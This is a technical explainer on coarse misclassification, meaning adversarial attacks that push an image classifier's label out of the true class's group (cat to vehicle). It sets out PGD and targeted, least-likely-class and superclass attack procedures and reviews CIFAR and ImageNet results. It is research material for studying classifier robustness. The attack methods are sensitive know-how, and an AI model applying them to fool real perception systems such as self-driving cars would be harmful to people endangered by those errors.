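# Coarse misclassification in image classifiers and the attacks that cause it

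## What is a coarse misclassification?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A coarse misclassification is an error in which the label falls outside the whole family of related classes that contains the right one. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and a very slight change to the pixel values, often too slight for a person to notice, can make them return a wrong label. The method for finding such a change is called an adversarial attack, and the altered picture is called an adversarial example. Research on these attacks has mostly treated all wrong labels as equally bad, although coarse misclassifications are usually worse than other errors.

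A small change to the pixels in a photograph of a Persian cat might make a classifier return "Siamese cat". It might also make the classifier return a vehicle, which could be any vehicle or a specific one the attacker chose beforehand, such as "minivan". The cat example comes from *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2022), which applies it to a self-driving car. Mistaking a Persian cat for a Siamese would hardly matter, but mistaking it for a sign that sets a minimum speed of 120 km/h may cause an accident. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Virmaux and colleagues, 2021) similarly argues that mistaking a pedestrian for a car is far more dangerous than mistaking a car for a bus.

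In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label, while in a targeted attack the attacker wants a specific one, such as "minivan". A coarse attack has a more specific goal than an untargeted attack but a less specific one than a targeted attack. For an image of a cat, the attacker wants any label that is not a kind of cat.

### Scores, losses and small changes

The network ends in a list of raw scores, one per class, and each of these scores is a logit. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, so that they behave like probabilities:

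$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For an image $x$, the classifier returns the class $f(x)$ with the largest $p_i$, which is also the class with the largest logit. For example, a toy classifier with four classes might give the cat photograph the logits 5 for Persian cat, 4 for Siamese cat, 1 for minivan and 0 for speed sign. The probabilities are then about 0.72, 0.26, 0.013 and 0.005, so the classifier correctly returns Persian cat.

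Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the classifier does on an image whose true class is $y$:

$$L(x, y) = -\ln p_y$$

For the toy classifier and the cat, the loss is about 0.33. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the right class approaches one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the network fixed and adjusts the image to increase it.

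How much adjusting still counts as slight? Ideally the answer would follow human eyesight, but perceptual distance is hard to measure, as Ma and colleagues concede, and researchers usually substitute a norm, a single number for the size of the change. Let $\delta$ be the list of changes to the pixel values, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Two norms matter for what follows:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_k |\delta_k|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k \delta_k^2}$$

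The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The l-2 norm is straight-line distance. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest norm that the attacker may use. Ma and colleagues allow 8/255 in the l-infinity norm and 0.5 in the l-2 norm. The l-infinity budget lets an attacker change every value in the picture by up to about three per cent of the full range. The l-2 budget lets an attacker change one value by half the range, about sixteen times what the l-infinity budget allows, if all the other values stay the same. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person.

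Researchers can fix a budget $\epsilon$ and ask whether an attack succeeds within it, or fix the success condition and look for the smallest change that meets it. Work on coarse attacks uses both approaches.

The standard method for the fixed-budget problem is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it, for the l-infinity norm, essentially as

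$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps only this direction, so each value moves up or down by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then pulls back any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original image. Kumano and colleagues ran 100 steps with $\alpha = 2/255$ and $\epsilon = 8/255$. Without the projection, a pixel value that moved the same way at every step would change by 200/255, most of the way from black to white. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen class $t$ and reverses the sign of the step, so that the loss on $t$ falls.

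Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that PGD is good at finding high-loss inputs. They started it from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of five test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But a high loss on "Persian cat" means only that Persian cat has a low probability, and any other class could have replaced it. If an attacker lowers the Persian cat logit in the toy classifier from 5 to 3 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss rises from 0.33 to 1.36 and the label becomes "Siamese cat". Ordinary untargeted attacks often change the label to another class in the same family, as in this example.

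Computing the gradient requires full access to the network's architecture and all its parameters. An attack with such access is called a white-box attack. An attacker without it can train or borrow a substitute network, attack that, and try the resulting picture on the real one. This is called a transfer attack, and it works often enough that Carlini and Wagner regard the white-box assumption as realistic as well as conservative. Transfer attacks are weaker than white-box attacks, however. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46 per cent accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64 per cent against transfer attacks.

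### Three conditions for success

With two classes there is only one way to be wrong. With more than two, "misclassified" is ambiguous, and *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), a paper on attacks that corrupt training data, introduced the term "error specificity" for the missing piece of information, namely which errors the attacker is after. (In that paper "targeted" means something else again: that the attacker cares which samples go wrong.)

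A coarse attack fills in the missing piece with a grouping. Call the labels on the classifier's list fine classes. A grouping $T$ is a rule that assigns every fine class to one coarse group, so that $T(\text{Persian cat})$ and $T(\text{Siamese cat})$ are both "cats" and $T(\text{minivan})$ is "vehicles". The name of the group is the coarse label. For a true class $y$, let $S(y)$ be the set of all fine classes in the same group, $y$ itself included:

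$$S(y) = \{\, i : T(i) = T(y) \,\}$$

*Fooling the Big Picture in Classification Tasks* (Alkhouri, Atia and Mikhael, 2022) describes a two-stage system in which an ordinary classifier picks a fine class and $T$ then maps that class to its group, so no new kind of network is needed. People can choose different ways to group the classes, such as by dangerousness, which Kumano and colleagues mention as an alternative to visual similarity.

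If $x'$ is the altered image, the three attacks succeed under these conditions:

| Attack | Succeeds when | For the Persian cat |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | $f(x') \neq y$ | any label except "Persian cat" |
| Coarse | $f(x') \notin S(y)$ | any label that is not a cat |
| Targeted | $f(x') = t$ | "minivan" and nothing else |

An untargeted attacker needs any other class's logit to overtake Persian cat's, while a coarse attacker needs the logit of a class outside the group to overtake those of all the cats. In the toy classifier, minivan starts 4 behind Persian and 3 behind Siamese, so lowering only the Persian logit would still leave minivan 3 behind Siamese. Alkhouri and colleagues say that having to overtake the whole group distinguishes coarse attacks from earlier ones, whose requirements concern only the true class.

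Now suppose the target $t$ lies outside the group, as "minivan" does. Then the conditions nest. A picture that comes back as "minivan" has left the cats, and a picture that has left the cats is certainly no longer a Persian cat. Every success for the targeted attack is therefore a success for the coarse attack, and every success for the coarse attack is one for the untargeted attack. Write $r$ for the norm of the smallest change that meets each condition. A search through fewer admissible pictures cannot turn up a closer one, and so

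$$r_{\text{untargeted}} \le r_{\text{coarse}} \le r_{t}$$

Alkhouri and colleagues prove the first inequality in just this way, and the second needs no further idea.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the smallest l-2 change that turns the Persian cat into a Siamese has size 0.2, and that the figures are 0.5 for a minivan, 0.7 for a tabby cat and 0.9 for a speed sign. An untargeted attack then needs a change of size 0.2. A coarse attack needs 0.5, because the minivan is the nearest class that is not a cat. A targeted attack that aims for the speed sign needs 0.9. This is why Alkhouri and colleagues object to using an ordinary targeted attack to cause a coarse misclassification. An attacker who only wants to get out of the group gains nothing by choosing a specific class, and may have to make a more visible change to reach it.

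The tabby example shows why $t$ has to lie outside the group. A targeted attack with target "tabby cat" requires a perturbation of size 0.7, which is larger than the coarse attack requires, and one with target "Siamese cat" requires 0.2, which is smaller. Neither causes a coarse misclassification, and in general an attack with a target inside the group can require a larger or smaller perturbation than the coarse attack.

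The inequalities imply that if no change within a fixed budget $\epsilon$ can alter an image's fine class, then none can alter its coarse label, but the converse does not hold. An attack's failure to reach one chosen target class is only weak evidence that the coarse label is secure, since another class outside the group may be closer.

The inequality applies to the smallest change that exists, which an attack algorithm may not find. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as faster but often less accurate than attacking every possible target and keeping the closest result. A quick untargeted attack can therefore return a larger change than a careful targeted attack on the same image. This doesn't contradict the inequality, because the untargeted attack has failed to find the smallest change.

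The argument also assumes that the coarse label is derived from the fine prediction using $T$, but some models score the coarse groups separately. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with networks that compare a picture with written descriptions. Its method computes one set of probabilities for fine classes such as "horse" and another for parent classes such as "equine", and the two predictions need not agree. A change to the picture could in principle flip "equine" and leave "horse" unchanged, so for such models the nesting has to be checked by experiment.

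Depending on the size of the groups, the coarse attack can be the same as an untargeted or a targeted attack. If every group contains a single class, then $S(y) = \{y\}$, and leaving the group is the same as leaving the class, so the coarse attack is the untargeted attack. Kumano and colleagues and Alkhouri and colleagues both note this case. If only one class $t$ lies outside the group, then leaving the group means being classified as $t$, so the coarse attack is the targeted attack on $t$. A classifier with only two classes, each in its own group, meets both conditions, so all three attacks are the same. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent in binary classification. If one group contains every class, coarse misclassification is impossible.

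### The name and its synonyms

*On the Coarse Robustness of Classifiers* (Alkhouri, Bak and colleagues) defines a coarse misclassification as a misclassification of the coarse label, which happens when the prediction falls outside the set $S$. The phrase also appears in the title of *A Non-Targeted Attack Approach for the Coarse Misclassification Problem* (Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia, 2023). It could be misread as an error that is still roughly right, such as calling a Persian cat a Siamese, but people who use the phrase in print mean the opposite. This section calls the Siamese mistake a "within-group error". *On the Coarse Robustness of Classifiers* calls it "intra-set" and a coarse misclassification "inter-set". If the groups do not overlap, every wrong label is exactly one of the two.

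Other researchers have described the same idea under different names. Ma and colleagues call an image that causes a coarse misclassification a "hierarchical adversarial example", and Kumano and colleagues call it a "superclass adversarial example", where a superclass is a coarse group. The terms are nearly interchangeable, but their definitions differ on images that the classifier gets wrong even before they are altered.

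| Source | Class from which the prediction must depart | Condition on the unaltered image |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | group of the true class | classifier must get its fine class right |
| Kumano and colleagues | group of the true class | none |
| Alkhouri and colleagues | group of the class first predicted | none |

Suppose a classifier labels an image of a Persian cat "minivan" without any attack. Under Ma and colleagues' definition, this image can never yield a hierarchical adversarial example. The definition in *Superclass Adversarial Attack* already counts it as one, with a change of size zero. The formula in *Fooling the Big Picture* requires only that the coarse label differ from the one the classifier gave at first. The attacker would therefore have to move the prediction out of the vehicles, and a change that restored the correct label, "Persian cat", would count as a success.

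Images that are misclassified before any attack are not rare. One ordinarily trained network in Kumano and colleagues' study gave the correct coarse label to 87.5 per cent of unaltered pictures from CIFAR-100, the hundred-class companion of CIFAR-10. The other 12.5 per cent were coarse misclassifications without any attack. Carlini and Wagner similarly warn about attacks in general that if a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, an attack can succeed on a fifth of the images without changing them. The three definitions can differ only on images that the classifier initially gets wrong. For those images, the true class is the sensible reference point, because a self-driving car has to respond to the animal that is actually on the road. To measure the effect of the attack itself, an experimenter can still test only images that were classified correctly beforehand, as Ma and colleagues'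 definition does.

A smaller difference is whether groups can overlap. Kumano and colleagues assume that no fine class belongs to two groups, which a rule like $T$ guarantees. Ma and colleagues let groups overlap, so someone has to specify, for each image, which of its groups the prediction must fall outside.

Some papers use the same success condition without using any of these names. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts labels into groups and requires the attack to move the prediction to a label in a different group. It calls its attacks untargeted, and it uses "class" for the group and "label" for the fine class. In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025), the attacker generates a picture from a written description instead of altering a photograph. The groups there are "abstracted labels" from WordNet, a database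 that links words to broader terms, and the attack succeeds when the abstracted label is not among the ancestors of the predicted class. Dong and colleagues write of adversarial samples "targeting" superclasses, but they mean the superclass the picture already belongs to, which the attacker wants the prediction to leave, so these are not targeted attacks in the sense of the table above.

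## Which wrong classes do ordinary untargeted attacks produce?

Ordinary untargeted attacks usually move a picture into a class that resembles the true one. Whether that class is in the same coarse group depends on how large the groups are and how closely they follow visual similarity. Four in five errors stay inside the group under some groupings, and almost none do under others. The main counts of these errors date from 2020 and 2021, and many of the networks tested are now mostly of historical interest. Later work tests parts of the explanation on newer networks, but repeats of the counts are hard to find.

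### Errors on the CIFAR collections

Ma and colleagues ran untargeted PGD with 20 steps and an l-infinity budget of 8/255 against networks that had undergone ordinary training, adversarial training (a defence in which the network learns from attacked images), or TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. For the images whose fine class a network got wrong, they computed the percentage whose coarse label was still right. They did the same for each network's errors on unaltered images.

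| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5% | 80.0% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 75.6% | 35.6% | 39.1% |
| TRADES | 77.4% | 77.1% | 34.8% | 38.2% |

These percentages mean little unless we know how often a random wrong answer would fall in the same group as the true class. CIFAR-10 has only two groups, which *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) labels "Transportation" and "Animals". CIFAR-100 has twenty groups of five classes each.

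If an attack replaced the true class with another class at random, about 4.0 per cent of errors on CIFAR-100 would be within-group errors, because 4 of the 99 other classes share the true group. Ma and colleagues give the figure as 5 per cent, the chance of picking one group out of twenty. That is slightly too high because it counts all five classes in the true group, including the true class, which a wrong prediction cannot be. On CIFAR-10, an animal shares its group with 5 of the 9 other classes, and a vehicle with 3. The average chance of a within-group error over all ten classes is 47 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that Ma and colleagues use. If all the errors were on images of animals, the chance would be 56 per cent.

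The observed shares under PGD exceed all of these baselines. On CIFAR-100 they are nine to ten times chance, so correcting the baseline slightly strengthens the paper's argument. On CIFAR-10 they are only about 1.6 to 1.7 times chance, although the raw percentages look far more impressive.

But within-group errors can be well above chance without being the majority. When PGD was used without a target on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-100 network, more than 60 per cent of the errors left the group, which makes them coarse misclassifications. In Ma and colleagues' results, untargeted attacks mostly cause within-group errors on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100.

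The attacked and unaltered columns are also close to each other. The largest gap is about eight percentage points, for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the attack slightly raises the within-group share. But both percentages are shares of errors, and an attack produces many more errors, so it can cause many more coarse misclassifications while hardly changing the mix. Suppose, with invented totals, that the ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets 5 of 100 images wrong without an attack and 95 wrong under attack. With the shares in the table, coarse misclassifications rise from about 1 to 19. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that, for degrading coarse robustness, an image altered by untargeted PGD is "just as ineffective as an unperturbed one".

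The similar columns suggest that the attack mostly exploits confusions the network already has. A network that sometimes classifies unaltered images of ships as airplanes will make that error much more often under attack.

### Errors on ImageNet

ImageNet is a larger collection, with a thousand classes organised according to WordNet. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied which classes its images are assigned to after transfer attacks from one network to another. They used five convolutional networks (the older standard design for images) and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. To ensure that every error came from the attack, they kept only the 19,025 images that all seven networks classified correctly.

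PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack produced 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a second network, 173,549 from PGD and 115,695 from Carlini-Wagner. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small l-2 change that gives a chosen class the highest logit.

Ozbulak and colleagues aimed each attack at a chosen class $c$ on the first network. They call the transfer untargeted when the second network returns a class that is neither $c$ nor the true one. Since the attacks themselves were targeted, the study is indirect evidence about attacks that were untargeted from the start. It is still useful, because studies of transfer attacks commonly report this kind of success without checking which class the second network returned.

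The network assigned about 71 per cent of the adversarial examples to one of its top five classes for the unaltered picture. The true class ranked first, so only four of those five were wrong, and a wrong class picked at random would be one of them 0.4 per cent of the time. The network assigned nearly 60 per cent of the examples to the class ranked second or third.

The paper's count of top-five cases does not match the percentage it reports. The count is 215,717, which is 74.6 per cent of 289,244, but the text and tables both put the share at about 71 per cent. The percentage is probably right, because the separate results for the two attacks, 71.5 per cent for PGD and 70.5 per cent for Carlini-Wagner, together come to roughly 205,650 cases, or 71.1 per cent. The count probably has a wrong digit, since 205,717 would fit.

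Ozbulak and colleagues also counted how often the wrong class was in the same WordNet collection as the correct class. The table compares some of their results with the share expected if the wrong class were chosen at random, which is the number of other classes in the collection divided by 999.

| Collection | Classes | Chance of staying | Stayed in collection | Landed in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
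| Organism | 410 | 40.9% | 90.0% | 72.8% |
| Canine | 130 | 12.9% | 84.6% | 75.7% |
| Vehicle | 66 | 6.5% | 56.2% | 75.0% |
| Bird | 59 | 5.8% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| Hoofed mammal | 17 | 1.6% | 44.3% | 71.6% |
| Feline | 13 | 1.2% | 51.3% | 75.9% |
| Durable | 13 | 1.2% | 8.5% | 61.8% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 63.8% |

Attacked pictures of dogs were misclassified as another canine 84.6 per cent of the time, while those of hoofed mammals were misclassified as another hoofed mammal only 44.3 per cent of the time. There are 129 other canine classes for a dog but only 16 other hoofed classes for a hoofed mammal, so the gap in rates doesn't by itself show that similarity between classes matters much more for dogs. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge the effect of size but point out that birds, a smaller collection, still have a high rate.

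Dividing by chance overcorrects for the size of a collection. The hoofed mammals score 28 times chance and the canines less than 7 times, but the canines could not have exceeded 7.7 times because no rate can pass 100 per cent. Odds, the ratio of errors that stay within a collection to errors that leave it, have no such ceiling. In odds, the canines are at about 37 times chance and the hoofed mammals at about 49 times. By this measure the two collections are fairly similar, and most of the gap between the canines' 84.6 per cent and the hoofed mammals' 44.3 per cent comes from their sizes.

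Dogs also have a large effect on any average over ImageNet. Canine images made up 13 per cent of the source images but produced 18 per cent of the adversarial examples, about 21 per image against an overall average of 15. One plausible reason is that a dog picture is close to so many similar classes that a small perturbation in almost any direction reaches one of them.

Attacks can find a similar class that WordNet files in a different collection, which explains the apparent counterexamples in the last two rows of the table. Pictures from the "Mechanism" collection left it 98.4 per cent of the time, hardly less often than chance would predict, yet 63.8 per cent of them landed in the network's own top five. WordNet groups many manufactured objects by function, and two objects with the same function can look nothing alike. The top-five share varies much less from row to row than the share that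 stayed, and it does not depend on the size of the collection, so it is better evidence that attacks find classes the network considers similar.

Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many reported successes of transfer attacks are "plausible misclassifications". Mistaking one brown dog for another does little harm in most settings, but such errors are still failures, because all seven networks had labelled every source image correctly before the attack.

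### Similar in meaning or similar in appearance

A fixed grouping treats every class outside the group as equally wrong. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, used a graded measure instead. Wu-Palmer similarity compares two labels by their positions in the WordNet tree. If $a$ and $b$ are the labels and $m$ is their most specific common ancestor, it is

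$$\mathrm{Wup}(a,b) = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{depth}(m)}{\mathrm{depth}(a) + \mathrm{depth}(b)}$$

Two labels at depth 12 have a similarity of 0.83 if their common ancestor lies at depth 10, and 0.33 if it lies at depth 4. Mopuri and colleagues counted an error as semantic damage only when the similarity between the old and new labels was below 0.7. About 95 per cent of pairs of ImageNet classes fall below this threshold, so an attack that picked wrong classes at random would almost always count as damaging.

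One study tested seven attacks on four convolutional networks, using 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet pictures. The mildest errors came from the Carlini-Wagner attack and from DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that will alter the label. DeepFool almost always swapped the network's first and second choices, and it never pushed the original label below third place. PGD pushed the original label much further down and caused more semantic damage. On a summary score that rises as the original label falls in the ranking, PGD scored between 0.68 and 0.83 and DeepFool scored 0.02.

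Ozbulak and colleagues found almost no difference between PGD and Carlini-Wagner, with 85.7 per cent of dog pictures staying among the canine classes under PGD and 83.2 per cent under Carlini-Wagner. The two studies may disagree because they stopped their attacks at different points. Ozbulak and colleagues checked every picture after each iteration and stopped once it had become an adversarial example. A picture that stops just past the first boundary it crosses will tend to be in a neighbouring class, whichever attack moved it there. Without such a check, PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps, which may push the picture across more boundaries.

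Even PGD often produces a wrong class similar to the true one when the true class has many similar classes. Mopuri and colleagues took 800 pictures from 117 dog breeds and counted how often attacks on GoogLeNet changed the predicted breed to another breed. Attacks tailored to the individual picture did so very often. They warn that PGD and other strong attacks reach fooling rates above 85 per cent through such confusions, although dogs make up only about 12 per cent of the classes.

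They also looked at cases where the new label was far from the original in meaning. For example, DeepFool made GoogLeNet confuse brain coral with jackfruit. The two classes have a Wu-Palmer similarity of only 0.46, but both have a round, knobbly surface. To check whether the network represents such classes as similar, the researchers compared the weights in its last layer. Each class has a list of weights there that serves as its template, and the cosine of the angle between two templates measures how similar the classes are to the network. The cosine is below 0.1 for 95 per cent of class pairs. It was 0.17 and 0.23 in the two examples they show of labels distant in meaning, and in both the wrong label had the second-highest score before the attack.

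Shared surroundings can have the same effect. GoogLeNet confused a yurt with an alp, perhaps because both appear in open landscapes. It also confused eggnog with a mixing bowl, because eggnog usually comes in a bowl. Such errors would be coarse misclassifications under almost any grouping of classes by meaning. An attack that makes the smallest possible change can cause them.

### Why the nearest class is usually a similar one

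The last layer of a typical classifier receives a list of features $h$ and computes the logit of class $i$ as $z_i = w_i \cdot h$, where $w_i$ is the template for that class (a constant that many networks add makes no difference here). The decision boundary between the true class $y$ and another class $i$ is the set of points where their logits tie. In the space of features, the straight-line distance from the picture to that boundary is

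$$d_i = \frac{z_y - z_i}{\|w_y - w_i\|_2}$$

In the toy classifier from the previous section, the Persian cat has a logit of 5, the Siamese 4 and the minivan 1. Suppose the two cat templates are 1 apart and the Persian cat and minivan templates are 2 apart. The Siamese boundary is then at distance 1 and the minivan boundary at distance 2, so the smallest change that alters the label changes it to Siamese.

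Similarity affects both parts of this fraction. Similar classes respond to the same features, so a picture of one gives the other a high logit, which makes the numerator and the distance smaller. But similar classes also have similar templates, which makes the denominator smaller and the distance larger. If the two cat templates were only 0.4 apart, the Siamese boundary would be at distance 2.5 and the minivan would be closer. Geometry alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the nearest boundary belongs to a similar class, so the answer depends on how trained networks behave. In the four networks that Mopuri and colleagues tested, the nearest boundary DeepFool could find almost always belonged to the second-ranked class, and they report that the top-ranked labels are generally similar in both appearance and meaning.

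An attacker changes pixels, which moves the features only indirectly. For a small change, the same formula holds approximately if we replace the difference between templates with the gradient of $z_y - z_i$ with respect to the pixels.

PGD does not search for the nearest boundary at all, so its preference for similar classes needs a separate explanation. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss supplies one. Differentiating the loss gives

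$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \, \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

Each term in the sum is a direction that raises one wrong class's score relative to the true class's, weighted by the wrong class's current probability. For the Persian cat, the Siamese has a probability of 0.26 and the minivan 0.013, so the direction that favours the Siamese gets twenty times the weight of the minivan's, and 94 per cent of the total across all wrong classes. The first step usually makes the Siamese more likely, which increases its weight in the next step. The sign function in PGD distorts the direction somewhat, but the attack still starts with a strong bias towards the class that was in second place.

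This is also consistent with Ma and colleagues' counts, in which errors on attacked images resemble errors on unaltered ones. When a network classifies a picture correctly, the other classes to which it assigns high probability tend to be the ones it predicts when it makes an ordinary mistake.

### Tests of the explanation on newer work

If similar classes have nearer boundaries, a targeted attack should reach a similar class more easily than a dissimilar one. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, tested this with five attacks on three convolutional networks. They chose the most and least similar target for every class, using WordNet and three pretrained models as alternative measures of similarity. On average, the attacks reached the most similar target in 46 to 56 per cent of attempts, depending on the measure,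 and the least similar target in 39 to 44 per cent. Similar classes were modestly easier to reach, as predicted, but the attacks often reached very dissimilar ones too.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares attacks on images of increasing size and finds that larger images need less distortion for a given success rate, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. If attacks can often reach dissimilar classes, then untargeted attacks mostly produce similar ones largely because their objective doesn't favor dissimilar classes. A low rate of coarse misclassification under an untargeted attack is therefore poor evidence that the coarse label is safe.

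*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a method that attacks an adversarial example again to try to move it back into its true class. Some of these repairs fail when the original attack targeted a class that the network had ranked low. Other classes may then lie between the regions of the wrong class and the true class, and the second attack can end in one of them.

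Another possible source of coarse misclassifications from ordinary attacks is superposition, in which a network layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. In one artificial task from *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), seven classes share a two-dimensional layer, and the attack predicted from the overlaps matched the one PGD found. At least two of seven directions in a plane must lie within 52 degrees of each other, so classes could become neighbours through lack of room, whatever they depict. A toy task cannot establish how often this happens in large classifiers.

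The clearest exceptions to the tendency towards similar classes are attacks that apply the same change to every picture, which therefore can't be aimed at each picture's nearest class boundary. Mopuri and colleagues found that these universal perturbations consistently caused more semantic damage than attacks tailored to each picture, because they drove many different pictures into a few "sink" classes. After one universal perturbation was applied to all 50,000 validation images, the labels GoogLeNet predicted covered only 17 per cent of the classes.

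*Almost for Free* (2026), a draft with placeholders for some totals, reports a more extreme case with a single image filter. In the setting that kept the filtered pictures closer to the originals, 39.1 per cent of the successful attacks on a ResNet, a common convolutional network, ended in "window screen". An even spread over ImageNet's classes would put 0.1 per cent in each. In the setting that allowed more distortion, the most common class was "swing", and the two settings shared none of their five most common classes. The attack is untargeted, but most of the objects it caused the network to label "window screen" cannot have looked much like one.

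Ozbulak and colleagues report the same patterns for their two vision transformers as for the older network designs. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) extend some of these findings to more recent networks, including several transformers, but only for errors on unaltered images. They compared each network's most frequent confusions with the similarities between its class templates. The two agreed better in networks whose most similar classes also shared a more specific category in WordNet. If attacks exploit existing confusions, the errors they cause in these networks should follow the same similarities, but the study did not include attacks.

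Less is known about vision-language models. Dong and colleagues studied CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with written descriptions. PGD with an l-infinity budget of just 1/255 cut the accuracy of unprotected CLIP on ImageNet from 59 to 1.5 per cent. They did not count how many of those errors stayed within the parent class, and no such count seems to be available for other models of this type. CLIP also turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, so the same weighting by probability applies and PGD should again start towards the second choice. However, CLIP's templates come from the wording of the class descriptions, and it is not known how closely the similarities between them match those in a conventional classifier.

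## How does an attack change the coarse label within a fixed perturbation budget?

An attacker with a fixed perturbation budget can change the coarse label in two main ways. One is to run targeted attacks toward the classes outside the true group, one at a time, until one works. The other is to run a single attack with a loss that covers every class in the group. Both are small modifications of PGD. At a budget of 8/255, good versions of either change the coarse label of nearly every image on an ordinarily trained network, so the choice between them matters mainly for adversarially trained networks.

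### Early attacks

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, complained that untargeted attacks on ImageNet can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as one breed of sled dog for another. Their remedy was to aim at the class that the network considers least likely for the unaltered picture:

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_i \, p_i(x)$$

The attack then takes ordinary targeted PGD steps towards that class. In a well-trained network the least likely class is usually very unlike the true one, so a successful attack might turn a dog into an airplane. The method needs no grouping of classes because it takes the target from the network's own ranking. Kurakin and colleagues ran it against the Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Even at small budgets, it made the network misclassify most of the images it had previously got right.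 But they measured only accuracy, so their results don't show how many images moved to a different group.

The least likely class is also a hard target. In the earlier example, changing the label to minivan took an l-2 change of 0.5, and changing it to speed sign took 0.9. The speed sign has the lowest logit in the toy classifier, so the attack targets it. With a budget of 0.6, the attack cannot reach the speed sign label, although it could cause a coarse misclassification by targeting the minivan. The image might still enter the minivan region on the way to the speed sign, but only by chance.

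*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* provided the missing count in 2020. It sorts the thousand ImageNet classes into 11 groups based on WordNet and tests several attacks on 3,000 pictures, three from each class. The smallest group has 59 kinds of bird, and the largest has 172 kinds of device. The results below are for ResNet50, a 50-layer ResNet.

| Attack | Changed the fine class | Left the group |
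|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, many steps | 100% | 40.5% |
| Least likely class, one step | 85.0% | 52.6% |
| Random low-ranked class, many steps | 100% | 89.8% |
| Least likely class, many steps | 100% | 96.9% |
| Learnable filters | 99.9–100% | 99.9–100% |

With these groups, a wrong class picked at random would lie outside the true group 89.7 per cent of the time. The attack that draws its target from the low-ranked classes leaves the true group almost exactly as often, and targeting the least likely class adds another seven points. The remaining 3.1 per cent of pictures in that attack ended in a different class of their own group, perhaps because the least likely class sometimes belonged to that group or because the attack ran out of steps before reaching its target.

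The learnable filters were the only attack in the comparison with a loss that took all 11 groups into account. A small network learns to alter the picture in the way a photo filter would, for example by brightening it or sharpening its details, and at the same time to reduce

$$\sum_{i \in S(y)} \max(z_i, 0) \; - \max_{i \notin S(y)} z_i$$

The sum contains the positive logits of the true group, and the last term is the strongest logit outside it. Reducing the whole expression lowers the logits of all the plausible cat classes and raises that of one non-cat class. The attack only has to keep its changes close to those of the real filter, rather than within a norm budget, so its near-perfect rate isn't comparable with the others in the table.

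These attacks transferred poorly. When images made to attack ResNet50 were tested on AlexNet, an older network, the many-step least-likely-class attack changed the coarse label in 7.8 per cent of cases, and the learnable filters changed it in 8 to 29 per cent, depending on the filter.

### Trying every class outside the group

Ma and colleagues made sure that the target was outside the group by trying all such classes. Their attack works as follows for a picture of a Persian cat:

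1. List every fine class that is not a cat.
2. Take a class $t$ from the list and start from a random point within the budget.
3. Take a fixed number of PGD steps that lower the cross-entropy loss on $t$.
4. If the network now returns $t$, stop, because the attack has succeeded.
5. Otherwise cross $t$ off and go back to step 2. If no class is left, the attack has failed.

On CIFAR-100 the list has 95 target classes. At 20 steps per target, the attack requires up to 1,900 gradient computations per picture, compared with 20 for an untargeted attack. Ma and colleagues therefore tested the targeted attack on 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, although they had run the untargeted attack on the whole test set.

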